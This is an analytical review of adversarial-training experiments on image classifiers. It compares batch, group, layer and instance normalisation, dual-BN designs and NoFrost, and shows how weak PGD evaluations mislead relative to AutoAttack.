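Dual BN's drop of 5.14 points is normal. Pang and colleagues applied classical adversarial training to six architectures, and AutoAttack accuracy was 4.4 to 5.4 points below PGD-10 accuracy on all of them. Their ResNet-18, trained with nearly the same recipe, scored 82.52% on clean images, 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack. With its adversarial set, the dual-BN network is much like a classically trained one, only slightly less robust. Single BN is the exception, scoring 7% under AutoAttack when the usual five-point drop would have left it at about 45%.

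The 39-point gap is the difference between two upper bounds on robust accuracy. A stronger attack could lower the single-BN figure by at most another 7 points but could lower the dual-BN figure by more, so the true gap could be smaller.

PGD-10 would also have led a developer to choose the wrong network, because it makes single BN's higher clean accuracy seem worth a small loss in robustness. At 8/255, single BN gains 5.29 points on clean images and loses 1.58 in robustness under PGD-10. At 16/255, it gains 31.86 and loses 1.81. Under AutoAttack, the robustness losses are 39 and 23 points, respectively.

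The clean accuracy of 93.70% at 16/255 should have raised suspicion. It was almost equal to the 94.0% that the same architecture reached when trained only on clean images. It was also higher than at 8/255, although training against larger perturbations normally reduces clean accuracy more. With dual BN's adversarial set, clean accuracy followed the normal pattern and fell from 82.77% at 8/255 to 61.84% at 16/255.

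Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. Sampling error from the test images is at most half a point per score, far too small to matter for a 39-point gap, but a second single-BN network might collapse to a greater or lesser degree. They also don't report the step size or number of restarts for PGD-10, so they presumably used the settings of Pang and colleagues. With those settings, the attack cannot cross the full permitted range at 16/255, because ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 20 levels and the range is 32 levels wide.

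That protocol would also mean keeping the checkpoint of each network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy during training. If PGD-10 overestimates the single-BN network's robustness more at some epochs than at others, this rule favours the epochs where the overestimate is largest.

Zhang and colleagues report only combined scores for AutoAttack's four searches, so their results measure the gap but don't show what caused it. If Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had broken most of the 4,272 images, the likely cause would be PGD-10's short run or fixed step size. If only the DLR loss or Square Attack had broken them, the suspected cause would be the cross-entropy gradients.

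### Separate statistics or separate affine parameters?

Zhang and colleagues trained two intermediate designs to find out whether dual BN's robustness comes from its separate statistics or its separate affine parameters. One calculates a single mean and standard deviation from the mixture of clean and adversarial images, then applies a different γ and β to each kind. The other normalises each kind with its own mean and standard deviation, then applies the same γ and β to both. Like dual BN, each design has an adversarial and a clean setting at test time.

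| Separate part | Setting | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine parameters | Adversarial | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 30.89% | 23.43% |
| Affine parameters | Clean | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% | 94.30% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Statistics | Adversarial | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 21.92% | 10.64% |
| Statistics | Clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 1.08% | 0.00% |

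Subtracting the single-BN scores gives the effect of each change on robust accuracy, in percentage points, with the adversarial setting in use:

| Change to single BN | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD-10, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate affine parameters only | +1.24 | +37.60 | +1.03 | +22.95 |
| Separate statistics only | −0.36 | +35.93 | −7.94 | +10.16 |
| Both (dual BN) | +1.58 | +39.16 | +1.81 | +22.66 |

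A researcher using only PGD-10 would have concluded that the design hardly matters at 8/255 and that separate statistics hurt robustness at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, separate statistics help at both budgets, and either change by itself recovers more than 90% of the gap at 8/255.

These results count against Xie and Yuille's explanation that mixed statistics are to blame. A network with mixed statistics and separate affine parameters does about as well as full dual BN at both budgets, so separate statistics are not necessary. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) had already found this on ImageNet in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*.

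Zhang and colleagues also conclude that separating the statistics matters less than separating the affine parameters. The evidence for this is good at 16/255, where the results are 23.43% and 10.64%. At 8/255 the difference is only 1.67 points, based on one training run for each variant. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) reports a standard deviation of 0.47 points under AutoAttack across five training runs of a related ResNet-18. The 1.67-point difference is therefore probably real, but it is small compared with the 36 points that separate statistics recover on their own.

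Separate statistics and separate affine parameters could both help because the statistics and affine parameters jointly set a trained layer's scale $a \approx \gamma/\sigma$ and offset $b = \beta - a\mu$. Suppose γ = 1 and β = 0 for both clean and adversarial images. If the clean features have mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5, the layer applies $a = 2$ and $b = -4$ to them. If the adversarial features have mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.7, it applies $a = 1.43$ and $b = -3.43$. Separate statistics therefore give each kind of image its own scale and offset even when the affine parameters are shared. The data determine these values, whereas training can adjust separate affine parameters freely. That freedom may matter more at 16/255, where the training problem is harder.

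The clean setting of the separate-statistics design does unexpectedly well at 8/255. It scores 89.22% on clean images, 6.45 points above dual BN's adversarial set, and 42.95% under AutoAttack, 3.24 points below it. Many users would accept that trade, but the result may not carry over to other conditions, because the same setting has no robustness under AutoAttack at 16/255.

### Using the "wrong" statistics

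If adversarial images needed their own statistics, normalising them with statistics from clean images should lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues first tested this with a variant of classical adversarial training, in which the network learned only from adversarial images but its batch-normalisation layers used the means and standard deviations of clean ones. Clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy stayed close to those of ordinary classical training. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the experiment has no AutoAttack score and PGD-10 had already missed a 39-point difference.

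The hybrid version is better evidence that a mismatch between images and statistics cannot easily explain the collapse under single BN. At 16/255, it sent adversarial images through the clean batch normalisation and clean images through the adversarial one. The network scored 59.56% on clean images, 31.25% under PGD-10 and 22.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.84%, 31.67% and 22.51% for ordinary dual BN. The swap therefore lowered clean accuracy by 2.28 percentage points and robustness by less than half a point, whereas mixing all the images in single BN left robustness at 0.48%.

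A further experiment recombined the parts of a dual-BN network after training. The features reaching a layer depend on the affine parameters of all earlier layers, so statistics from the clean branch describe features on a different scale and don't fit the adversarial affine parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore passed clean images through the network with the adversarial affine parameters in place and calculated new statistics. The table gives PGD-10 accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second.

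| Affine parameters | Statistics | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial, as trained | 51.33% / 46.19% | 31.67% / 22.51% |
| Adversarial | Clean images, recalculated | 51.75% / 46.55% | 32.73% / 24.40% |
| Adversarial | Clean branch, as trained | 17.1% / 9.16% | 10.02% / 9.80% |
| Clean | Any of the three kinds | at most 0.32% / 0.10% | at most 0.45% / 0.00% |

The network stayed as robust as before when it used the adversarial affine parameters with statistics recalculated entirely from clean images. It was not robust with the clean affine parameters, whichever statistics it used. PGD-10 and AutoAttack lead to the same conclusion here, so PGD-10 would have been enough for this experiment.

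The recalculation also weakens an argument for Xie and Yuille's two-domain hypothesis. They had found large differences between the statistics of the clean and adversarial branches, but those branches also had different affine parameters. When Zhang and colleagues used the same affine parameters for both kinds of image, the differences almost disappeared in every layer.

They then compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, 16/255, on a network trained on clean images. Noise reduced its accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6% and the attack reduced it to zero, yet both shifted the statistics by about the same amount. This may mean that adversarial images are not especially far from clean ones, as Zhang and colleagues argue. But the statistics record only the average and spread of each channel, and they may be too crude to test this claim, since they hardly distinguish random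 noise from a successful attack.

### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of dual BN in terms of two tasks rather than two domains. In hybrid training, one set of weights must both be accurate on clean images and resist attack, and these aims conflict. They argue that dual BN works because it gives each task some parameters of its own. If so, other ways of separating or reconciling the tasks should work too, and they tested one method of each kind at 16/255.

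To separate the tasks, they kept single BN throughout the network but gave it two final linear layers to produce the logits, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. To reconcile the tasks, they kept a single-BN network with one final layer and added a penalty to the loss whenever it gave different class probabilities for a clean image and its adversarial version. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

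$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only when the probabilities $p$ and $q$ are identical. If the network gives a clean image probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and its adversarial version 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.58.

| Network, 16/255 | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single BN | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Two final layers, adversarial one in use | 60.72% | 28.84% | 16.50% |
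| Two final layers, clean one in use | 91.43% | 2.21% | 1.30% |
| Single BN with KL loss | 68.86% | 33.61% | 23.60% |

PGD-10 would have given the wrong impression of both ideas. Under PGD-10, the second final layer appears to lower robustness by a point, whereas under AutoAttack it adds 16 points. The KL loss lowers clean accuracy by 25 points, and few people would accept that for the gain of less than 4 points in robustness that appears under PGD-10, but the gain under AutoAttack is 23 points.

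With the KL term, clean and adversarial images still share batch normalisation statistics and affine parameters, yet robustness is about as high as with dual BN. Sharing these layers is therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which also depends on the loss. TRADES, a widely used training method, contains the same kind of KL term, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their hypothesis may explain its success.

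They also describe the KL network as more robust than dual BN because it scores 23.60% against 22.51% under AutoAttack. That 1.09-point lead is doubtful. Nearly half of the paper's AutoAttack scores, including 23.60, 16.50 and 22.40, have a zero in the second decimal place. Only about one in ten would if they all came from 10,000 images, so many of them probably come from a sample of 1,000. The standard error of 23.60% would then be about 1.3 points, which is larger than the lead. The KL network's 7-point advantage on clean images is more convincing.

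It is also unclear how far the remedy extends. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille had tried a related penalty that pulls together the logits of each clean image and its adversarial version. With single BN, the penalty raised accuracy under their 2,000-step attack only from 20.9% to 23.0%.

The two-task hypothesis fits these experiments well. It correctly predicts that separate parameters will help even in the last layer, which the two-domain hypothesis gives no reason to expect. But it fits partly because it is so loose that nearly any successful change to hybrid training could count as separating or reconciling two tasks. A stricter test, which Zhang and colleagues did not run, would measure whether the clean and adversarial losses push the shared weights in opposite directions, and whether dual BN reduces that conflict.

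The hypothesis also doesn't explain why PGD-10 fails to find the adversarial examples, though competition between tasks may explain why a single-BN network is fragile. If the network simply gave up robustness for clean accuracy, its PGD-10 accuracy should fall to about zero, as it does with the clean set of dual BN, but it stayed at 29.86%.

### Networks without batch statistics

Layer, group and instance normalisation calculate their statistics from one image at a time. Layer normalisation uses all the channels together, group normalisation uses several at a time, and instance normalisation uses each channel separately. Clean and adversarial images never mix in these layers, so mixed statistics cannot cause any weakness.

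In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report training such networks at 16/255 with one or two sets of affine parameters. They also included a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of using convolutional filters throughout.

| Network | PGD-10, one set | PGD-10, two sets | AutoAttack, one set | AutoAttack, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, layer normalisation | 18.81% | 26.98% | 11.80% | 16.90% |
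| ResNet, group normalisation | 21.94% | 29.36% | 14.50% | 18.30% |
| ResNet, instance normalisation | 23.06% | 25.27% | 1.20% | 16.10% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 33.60% | 30.08% | 1.84% | 12.44% |

(For the vision transformer, the printed labels assign the robust scores to the clean parameters and the zero scores to the adversarial ones. Every other network has the opposite pattern, so the labels are probably swapped, and the table here assumes so.)

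Two sets of affine parameters improved AutoAttack accuracy in all four cases, but the measured effect was often very different under PGD-10. With instance normalisation, the gain was 15 points under AutoAttack but only 2 under PGD-10. For the vision transformer, two sets were 10.6 points better than one under AutoAttack but 3.5 points worse under PGD-10. With layer and group normalisation, the gains were larger under PGD-10 (8.2 and 7.4 points) than under AutoAttack (5.1 and 3.8 points). A comparison under PGD-10 can therefore be wrong in either direction, and large errors can occur without batch normalisation.

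Models without batch normalisation also collapse under AutoAttack. With one set of parameters, instance normalisation and the vision transformer both fell below 2%, though neither mixes statistics between images. This is further evidence against mixed statistics as the general explanation.

### Does single BN always collapse?

All of these experiments use CIFAR-10, and the main ones use one architecture. Some older evidence also suggests that single BN can remain robust after hybrid training. Xie and Yuille reported that their ImageNet networks withstood strong attacks when the budget was 8/255 instead of 16/255, and they cited earlier work with similar findings on CIFAR-10. They suggested that smaller perturbations and simpler datasets bring clean and adversarial images closer together. These findings seem to conflict with the 7.03% that single BN scored on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But in their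 own tests, Xie and Yuille used PGD aimed at one random wrong class, and a network can withstand many steps of that attack and still fail under AutoAttack.

Waseda and colleagues provide a closer comparison under AutoAttack at 8/255. They trained networks on clean and adversarial CIFAR images, using either shared or separate batch-normalisation layers for the two kinds of image. Their loss also penalised differences between the internal features for a clean image and its adversarial version. They tested the networks with separate layers using the adversarial layers.

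| Dataset | Network | Shared BN, AutoAttack | Separate BN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 46.50% | 47.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 41.17% | 47.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 19.66% | 22.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 20.72% | 24.32% |

Separate layers were better in all four cases. They raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points and robustness by 1.5 to 6.1 points, far less than 39. One other result does match closely. When Waseda and colleagues switched the final version of their CIFAR-10 network to its clean set, it kept 92.84% accuracy on clean images but only 1.98% under 20-step PGD.

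The extra penalty probably accounts for most of the difference, since it works much like the KL loss that restored single BN's performance at 16/255. Waseda and colleagues did not train a shared-BN network without the penalty, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 7.03%. They do limit the 39-point figure to hybrid training whose loss does not tie the network's response to an adversarial image to its response to the clean original.

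## Do other comparisons of normalisation layers change with the attack?

Some comparisons do change with the attack, and the clearest case is older than AutoAttack. In 2019, Xie and Yuille compared single and dual BN on ImageNet. Single BN was 4.4 points ahead under PGD-10 but 17.4 points behind under PGD with 2,000 steps. Other comparisons have kept the same order under every attack tried so far. The order seems least stable when networks train on clean and adversarial images together.

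### ImageNet: the order flips between 20 and 100 steps

Xie and Yuille trained versions of ResNet-152 and tested each with their random-target PGD attack at 16/255, using five different numbers of steps. They also varied the number of PGD steps in training. The dual-BN rows below use the adversarial set.

| Training attack | Network | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
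| PGD-30 | Single BN | 56.2% | 53.0% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| PGD-30 | Dual BN | 51.8% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| PGD-20 | Single BN | 55.9% | 52.5% | 31.7% | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| PGD-20 | Dual BN | 52.8% | 49.9% | 39.3% | 35.5% | 34.1% |
| PGD-10 | Single BN | 56.6% | 55.1% | 28.8% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| PGD-10 | Dual BN | 53.5% | 49.9% | 38.7% | 34.3% | 32.8% |
| PGD-5 | Single BN | 41.5% | 17.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
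| PGD-5 | Dual BN | 53.0% | 49.8% | 38.0% | 33.3% | 31.2% |

After training with 30, 20 or 10 steps, single BN is more robust than dual BN at 20 test steps and less robust at 100. This is partly because PGD-100, unlike PGD-20, has enough steps to cross the whole permitted range. This doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the first single-BN network loses another 14.7 points between 100 and 2,000 steps, while its dual-BN counterpart loses only 2.6.

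The single-BN network with the best PGD-10 score in the table, 56.6%, falls to 3.2%. After PGD-5 training, however, dual BN already leads by 11.5 points under PGD-10, because ten small steps are enough to make the single-BN network misclassify many images.

PGD-10 was just as misleading about the value of clean training images. Xie and Yuille kept all the adversarial images in each mini-batch and removed a growing share of the clean ones. They used single BN and PGD-30 training throughout.

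| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Under PGD-10, keeping all the clean images appears to improve both clean accuracy (by 15.7 points) and robustness (by 3.7). Under PGD-2000, it lowers robustness by 18.3 points. The dip at 60% has no obvious cause and may mean that repeated training runs would differ by several points, but the overall loss is much larger.

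### Logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. It adds a penalty to hybrid training whenever a clean image and its adversarial version produce different logits. Xie and Yuille write that Kannan and colleagues reported 30.2% accuracy on ImageNet against a suite of eight attacks that included PGD-10, and that Engstrom and colleagues then measured 0% in an independent evaluation.

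Xie and Yuille reproduced the problem with the original training settings. Their network had 38.1% accuracy under PGD-10 and 2.1% under PGD-2000. They then changed the settings one at a time. The optimiser, the learning rate and the number of processors made little difference, but training with PGD-30 instead of PGD-10 raised accuracy under PGD-2000 from 3.3% to 23.0%.

Their results also show how much the penalty's apparent benefit depends on the test. The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from adding logit pairing to each network.

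| Training attack | Single BN, PGD-10 | Single BN, PGD-2000 | Dual BN, PGD-10 | Dual BN, PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-30 | −7.4 | +2.1 | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| PGD-20 | −5.8 | +5.6 | −4.0 | +1.7 |
| PGD-10 | −9.3 | +0.1 | −4.5 | +1.1 |
| PGD-5 | +8.1 | +0.3 | −3.4 | +1.7 |

The penalty's effect changes sign in six of the eight comparisons. In most cases, PGD-10 makes the penalty look harmful when it is neutral or mildly useful. For single BN with PGD-5 training, PGD-10 shows an 8-point gain on a network that has almost no robustness with or without the penalty.

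### Smaller effects, and an order that holds

A weak attack can also miss a modest improvement. For the last ten epochs of training, Xie and Yuille switched batch normalisation from mini-batch statistics to the fixed averages it uses at test time. They tried this in twelve settings, covering three training methods and four training attacks. Under PGD-2000, the switch raised accuracy in all twelve, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. Under PGD-10, it lowered accuracy slightly in six and raised it in the other six, so a researcher who tested only with PGD-10 would probably have dropped the idea.

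Xie and Yuille's comparison of network depths, by contrast, changed little with the attack. They trained networks of 152, 200, 338, 518 and 638 layers on adversarial images only, with the same switch to fixed averages. Accuracy rose with every increase in depth under both attacks, from 52.4% to 57.2% under PGD-10 and from 42.2% to 46.7% under PGD-2000. PGD-10 overestimated robustness by about the same amount at each depth, so both attacks gave the same ranking and a similar gain.

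### The two-domain hypothesis and group normalisation

Xie and Yuille based their two-domain hypothesis partly on earlier findings that adversarial images produce noisier feature maps than clean images and that classifiers can tell the two apart.

If mixed statistics cause the harm from training on clean images, group normalisation should remove it as effectively as dual BN does, because group normalisation never computes statistics across images.

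The group-normalised network was a more precise test than dual BN because it avoided mixed statistics without separating the affine parameters. After hybrid training, its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 39.0%, almost the same as the 39.2% after training on adversarial images alone, and its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 500 to 2,000 lowered its robust accuracy by only half a point.

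The hypothesis looked strong on this evidence. Xie and Yuille had also been more careful than most, since they ran up to 2,000 steps and checked that the accuracy had levelled off. But levelling off shows only that more steps of this particular search would gain little. Their search pushed each image towards one class picked at random from the 999 wrong ones, and that class may be hard to reach. For example, it may be much easier to make a model mistake one dog breed for another than for a teapot.

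### The same layers under an untargeted attack

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with an untargeted attack. They tracked the robust accuracy of a 50-layer network during hybrid training. With shared batch normalisation, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end. The same happened with shared layer and group normalisation, neither of which mixes statistics between images.

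They then gave clean and adversarial images separate scales and offsets. All three kinds of layer became robust, with accuracy close to dual BN's, which was above 34%. A fourth network used one set of batch statistics for both kinds of image and separated only the scales and offsets. It also matched dual BN.

These results undermine the two-domain explanation. Keeping the statistics unmixed did not protect the networks that shared their affine parameters, and the network that separated them was not harmed by mixed statistics. Xie and Yuille's cleanest evidence that mixed statistics were to blame was a group-normalised network that their weaker test had shown to be robust.

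Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement over group normalisation to the strength of the test. They say their untargeted attack exposed failures that the targeted one would have missed. This explanation is plausible, but several other things also changed.

| | Xie and Yuille | Rebuffi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 |
| Budget | 16/255 | 4/255 |
| Training attack | 30 steps, random target | 2 steps, untargeted |
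| Test attack | Up to 2,000 steps, random target | 40 steps, untargeted |
| Robust accuracy, shared group normalisation | 39.0% | Almost zero |

The layers were not quite identical either, because Rebuffi and colleagues combined group normalisation with a method that standardises the convolutional weights.

The training attack is the most serious rival explanation. In Xie and Yuille's experiments, cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered single BN's accuracy under the same PGD-2000 test from 20.9% to zero. They trained their group-normalised network only with PGD-30. Two-step training might have destroyed its robustness too, in which case the random-target test could have been adequate. Running an untargeted attack on a group-normalised network trained with PGD-30 would directly test which explanation is right.

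Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which used ten-step training, sharing the parameters of group normalisation lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 4 points, far less than the collapse that Rebuffi and colleagues saw. The size of the loss probably depends on both the training attack and the test.

### Separation outside the normalisation layers

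Rebuffi and colleagues also tested a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, which uses layer normalisation. With all parameters shared, hybrid training gave it 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. A stronger attack could not lower that robust accuracy, so this result does not need a retest.

They then gave clean and adversarial images separate copies of various small parts of the network. The smallest part was the classification token, an extra learned vector that the transformer processes along with the image patches. Adding a second token takes 768 more parameters.

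| Separate part | Extra parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Classification token | 768 | 49.87% |
| All layer-normalisation scales and offsets | about 38,000 | 50.02% |
| Position information | about 151,000 | 49.99% |
| Patch embedding (the first layer) | about 591,000 | 50.69% |

It hardly matters where the separate parameters are. A token restored as much robustness as separate normalisation parameters did, even though it is unrelated to normalisation statistics. This fits the two-task hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues better than any account based on batch statistics, although Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theory of why so few parameters make such a difference.

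They also tested two of their networks with a stronger combination of AutoAttack and the MultiTargeted attack. The accuracy of the network trained with classical adversarial training fell from 56.19% under 40-step PGD to 54.15%. A hybrid network with separate tokens and slightly more weight on adversarial images fell from 52.19% to 49.55%. The order stayed the same, and the gap grew from 4.0 to 4.6 points.

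### CIFAR-10 as a supposed safe case

Xie and Yuille believed that single BN is safe on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They based this on two papers from 2018, two years before AutoAttack was published.

Zhang and colleagues later measured 7.03% with AutoAttack, which shows that CIFAR-10 was not a safe case for their training recipe. Their PGD-10 score alone would have supported the old belief that it was.

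An earlier experiment gives a less extreme result. In *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with and without batch normalisation, and reported results for both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. Their mixed training adds the clean and adversarial losses with equal weight, as in the hybrid training of Zhang and colleagues.

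| Training | Batch normalisation | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | No | 55.84% | 29.77% | 21.33% |
| Adversarial images only | Yes | 66.44% | 34.03% | 24.26% |
| TRADES | No | 67.26% | 25.84% | 17.34% |
| TRADES | Yes | 70.42% | 24.24% | 17.18% |
| Mixed | No | 81.07% | 24.41% | 16.47% |
| Mixed | Yes | 51.34% | 23.69% | 12.46% |

The mixed rows show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The two networks are only 0.7 points apart under PGD-10, but under AutoAttack the network without batch normalisation leads by 4.0 points. With TRADES, the gap instead shrinks from 1.6 points under PGD-10 to 0.2 under AutoAttack.

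The mixed network with batch normalisation also did much better under AutoAttack than the comparable single-BN network of Zhang and colleagues, which kept 0.48% accuracy at the same budget. The two networks clearly differ, since their clean accuracies are 51.34% and 93.70% respectively. The lower clean accuracy is strange, because the network did worse on clean images when trained on both clean and adversarial images than when trained on adversarial images alone.

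One possible cause is how the images were grouped into mini-batches. If clean and adversarial images are in separate mini-batches, each kind is normalised with its own statistics in training but with a blend of the two at test time, which would hurt accuracy on both. Whatever the cause, the accuracy of single BN at 16/255 does not always fall to near zero under AutoAttack, and reproducing the 39-point gap would require handling mini-batches in exactly the same way.

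### Removing batch normalisation: NoFrost

If mixed statistics are the problem, another solution is to remove batch normalisation entirely. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called NoFrost, which applies hybrid training to a network that standardises each layer's weights, instead of the features, to keep its signals stable. Clean and adversarial images share every parameter.

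Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Their white-box tests used 20 steps. They also ran a shortened AutoAttack consisting of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss, without FAB, Square Attack or the targeted search. These are the results for 50-layer networks:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Shortened AutoAttack |
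|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, hybrid training | 59.28% | 13.57% | 7.80% | 8.46% | 6.23% |
| Batch normalisation, TRADES | 49.25% | 14.80% | 9.20% | 8.19% | 6.66% |
| NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 11.96% | 13.37% | 9.36% |

(The abstract of *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* gives NoFrost 23.56% under PGD, about a point more than the results table.)

NoFrost still ranks first, but its lead over ordinary hybrid training shrinks from 8.9 points under PGD to 3.1 under the shortened AutoAttack. With 26-layer networks, the lead shrinks from 1.7 to 1.3 points. Three training runs of the smaller NoFrost network gave a standard deviation of 0.09 points under the shortened AutoAttack, so chance variation in its training is unlikely to explain the remaining lead.

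Rebuffi and colleagues object that removing batch normalisation in this way harms robustness against stronger attacks. They cite a discussion in NoFrost's public code repository and give no figures of their own. The published results partly support the objection. They show that PGD overstates NoFrost's robustness by more points than it does its rivals', but they don't show the ranking reversing.

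NoFrost could still fall behind, because its remaining lead is only 3 points and Wang and colleagues left out the targeted DLR attack, the most dependable part of AutoAttack.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of PGD with momentum. Under this attack, ordinary hybrid training scored 10.28%, below its PGD score, while NoFrost scored 36.11%, almost 14 points above its PGD score. When an attack works well on one network and poorly on the other, that is a reason to try several more attacks before trusting a small difference between the networks.

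The comparison with dual BN also needs care because the dual-BN network was using its clean BN set and must have had no robustness. Wang and colleagues report that NoFrost beats it by 11.96 points under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, with slightly higher clean accuracy, but 11.96% is NoFrost's entire score under that attack.

They also averaged the two sets' logits. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial set, a 26-layer dual-BN network scored 6.27% under the same attack, against 6.34% for NoFrost. The two were about equally robust, but NoFrost had higher clean accuracy, at 70.13% against 57.08%. This gain is useful if it holds under full AutoAttack, because NoFrost does not require anyone to choose a set of layers at test time.

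Wang and colleagues compared NoFrost with two fast forms of adversarial training at smaller perturbation budgets. At 4/255, NoFrost scored 36.14% under PGD-10 and 36.05% under PGD-50, while the better of the other two scored 32.77% and 31.88%. The order was the same at 2/255. PGD-50 repeats the test with more steps, but both attacks are forms of PGD, so the comparison cannot rule out a weakness that only an attack with a different loss would reveal.

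When Wang and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation in hybrid training, accuracy rose from 10.55% to 11.06%, but this was measured only under PGD. Instance normalisation with shared parameters is one of the designs that collapsed under AutoAttack in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, so a half-point gain under PGD is little evidence that such a network is more robust.

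### Training on adversarial images only

The ranking is more stable across attacks when training uses no clean images. Sridhar and colleagues compared a large convolutional network with and without batch normalisation after classical adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they trained with a perturbation budget about 10% larger than the test budget and evaluated with 200-step PGD and AutoAttack.

| Test budget | Lead of batch normalisation, 200-step PGD | Lead of batch normalisation, AutoAttack |
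|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 4.02 points | 4.90 points |
| 10/255 | 4.97 points | 5.13 points |
| 16/255 | 5.02 points | 5.62 points |

Batch normalisation was better at every budget, and the choice of attack changed its lead by less than a point. It also led in the 18-layer networks in the earlier table, by 4.3 points under PGD-10 and 2.9 under AutoAttack. Sridhar and colleagues attribute the benefit to smoother training. On MNIST with the largest budget, the network without batch normalisation failed to train.

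Benz, Zhang and Kweon report in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* that batch normalisation made no difference to the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Sridhar and colleagues found a benefit under both PGD and AutoAttack, so the disagreement probably has more to do with the networks and budgets than with the attacks. Neither study found the harm that batch normalisation seems to do in hybrid training.

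### Training on clean images only

Networks trained without adversarial images show the opposite effect. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compares convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation under a 20-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised an eight-layer network's accuracy on clean images from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, accuracy under attack fell from 27.1% to about 10%.

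They also tested public ImageNet networks that are available with and without batch normalisation. Across four depths of the same design, batch normalisation lowered top-five accuracy under PGD by 8.5 to 11.0 points.

The robust accuracy of 52.9% was probably measured with a much smaller perturbation budget than the usual 8/255, at which it would be remarkable for a network with no adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues set the budget to 0.03 after rescaling the images to unit variance, which would correspond to roughly 2/255 on the ordinary scale. At 8/255, the difference between networks with and without batch normalisation disappears. Wang and colleagues found that a 50-layer network with ordinary training had a robust accuracy of 0.04% with batch normalisation and 0.00% without it.

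Galloway and colleagues say their tests were not meant as a formal security evaluation, but some of them don't depend on gradients. Random noise lowered the accuracy of the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network to 79% without batch normalisation and 73% with it. On a standard set of image corruptions, batch normalisation increased the errors for every type and intensity of noise in all the networks they tried. A network cannot do well on random noise by giving an attacker misleading gradients, so these results make it less likely that the PGD difference is an artefact. The ImageNet results support this less strongly, because batch normalisation sometimes helped those networks with noise while still hurting them under PGD.

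Benz and colleagues provide the best retest. They trained nine pairs of networks, with and without batch normalisation, on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which uses differences between logits instead of cross-entropy. They ran each attack with a limit of 1/255 on the change to each pixel, and again with a limit of 0.25 on the L2 norm of the whole change. The network without batch normalisation was more robust in all 36 comparisons.

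The size of the difference was less certain than its direction. These are the results for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
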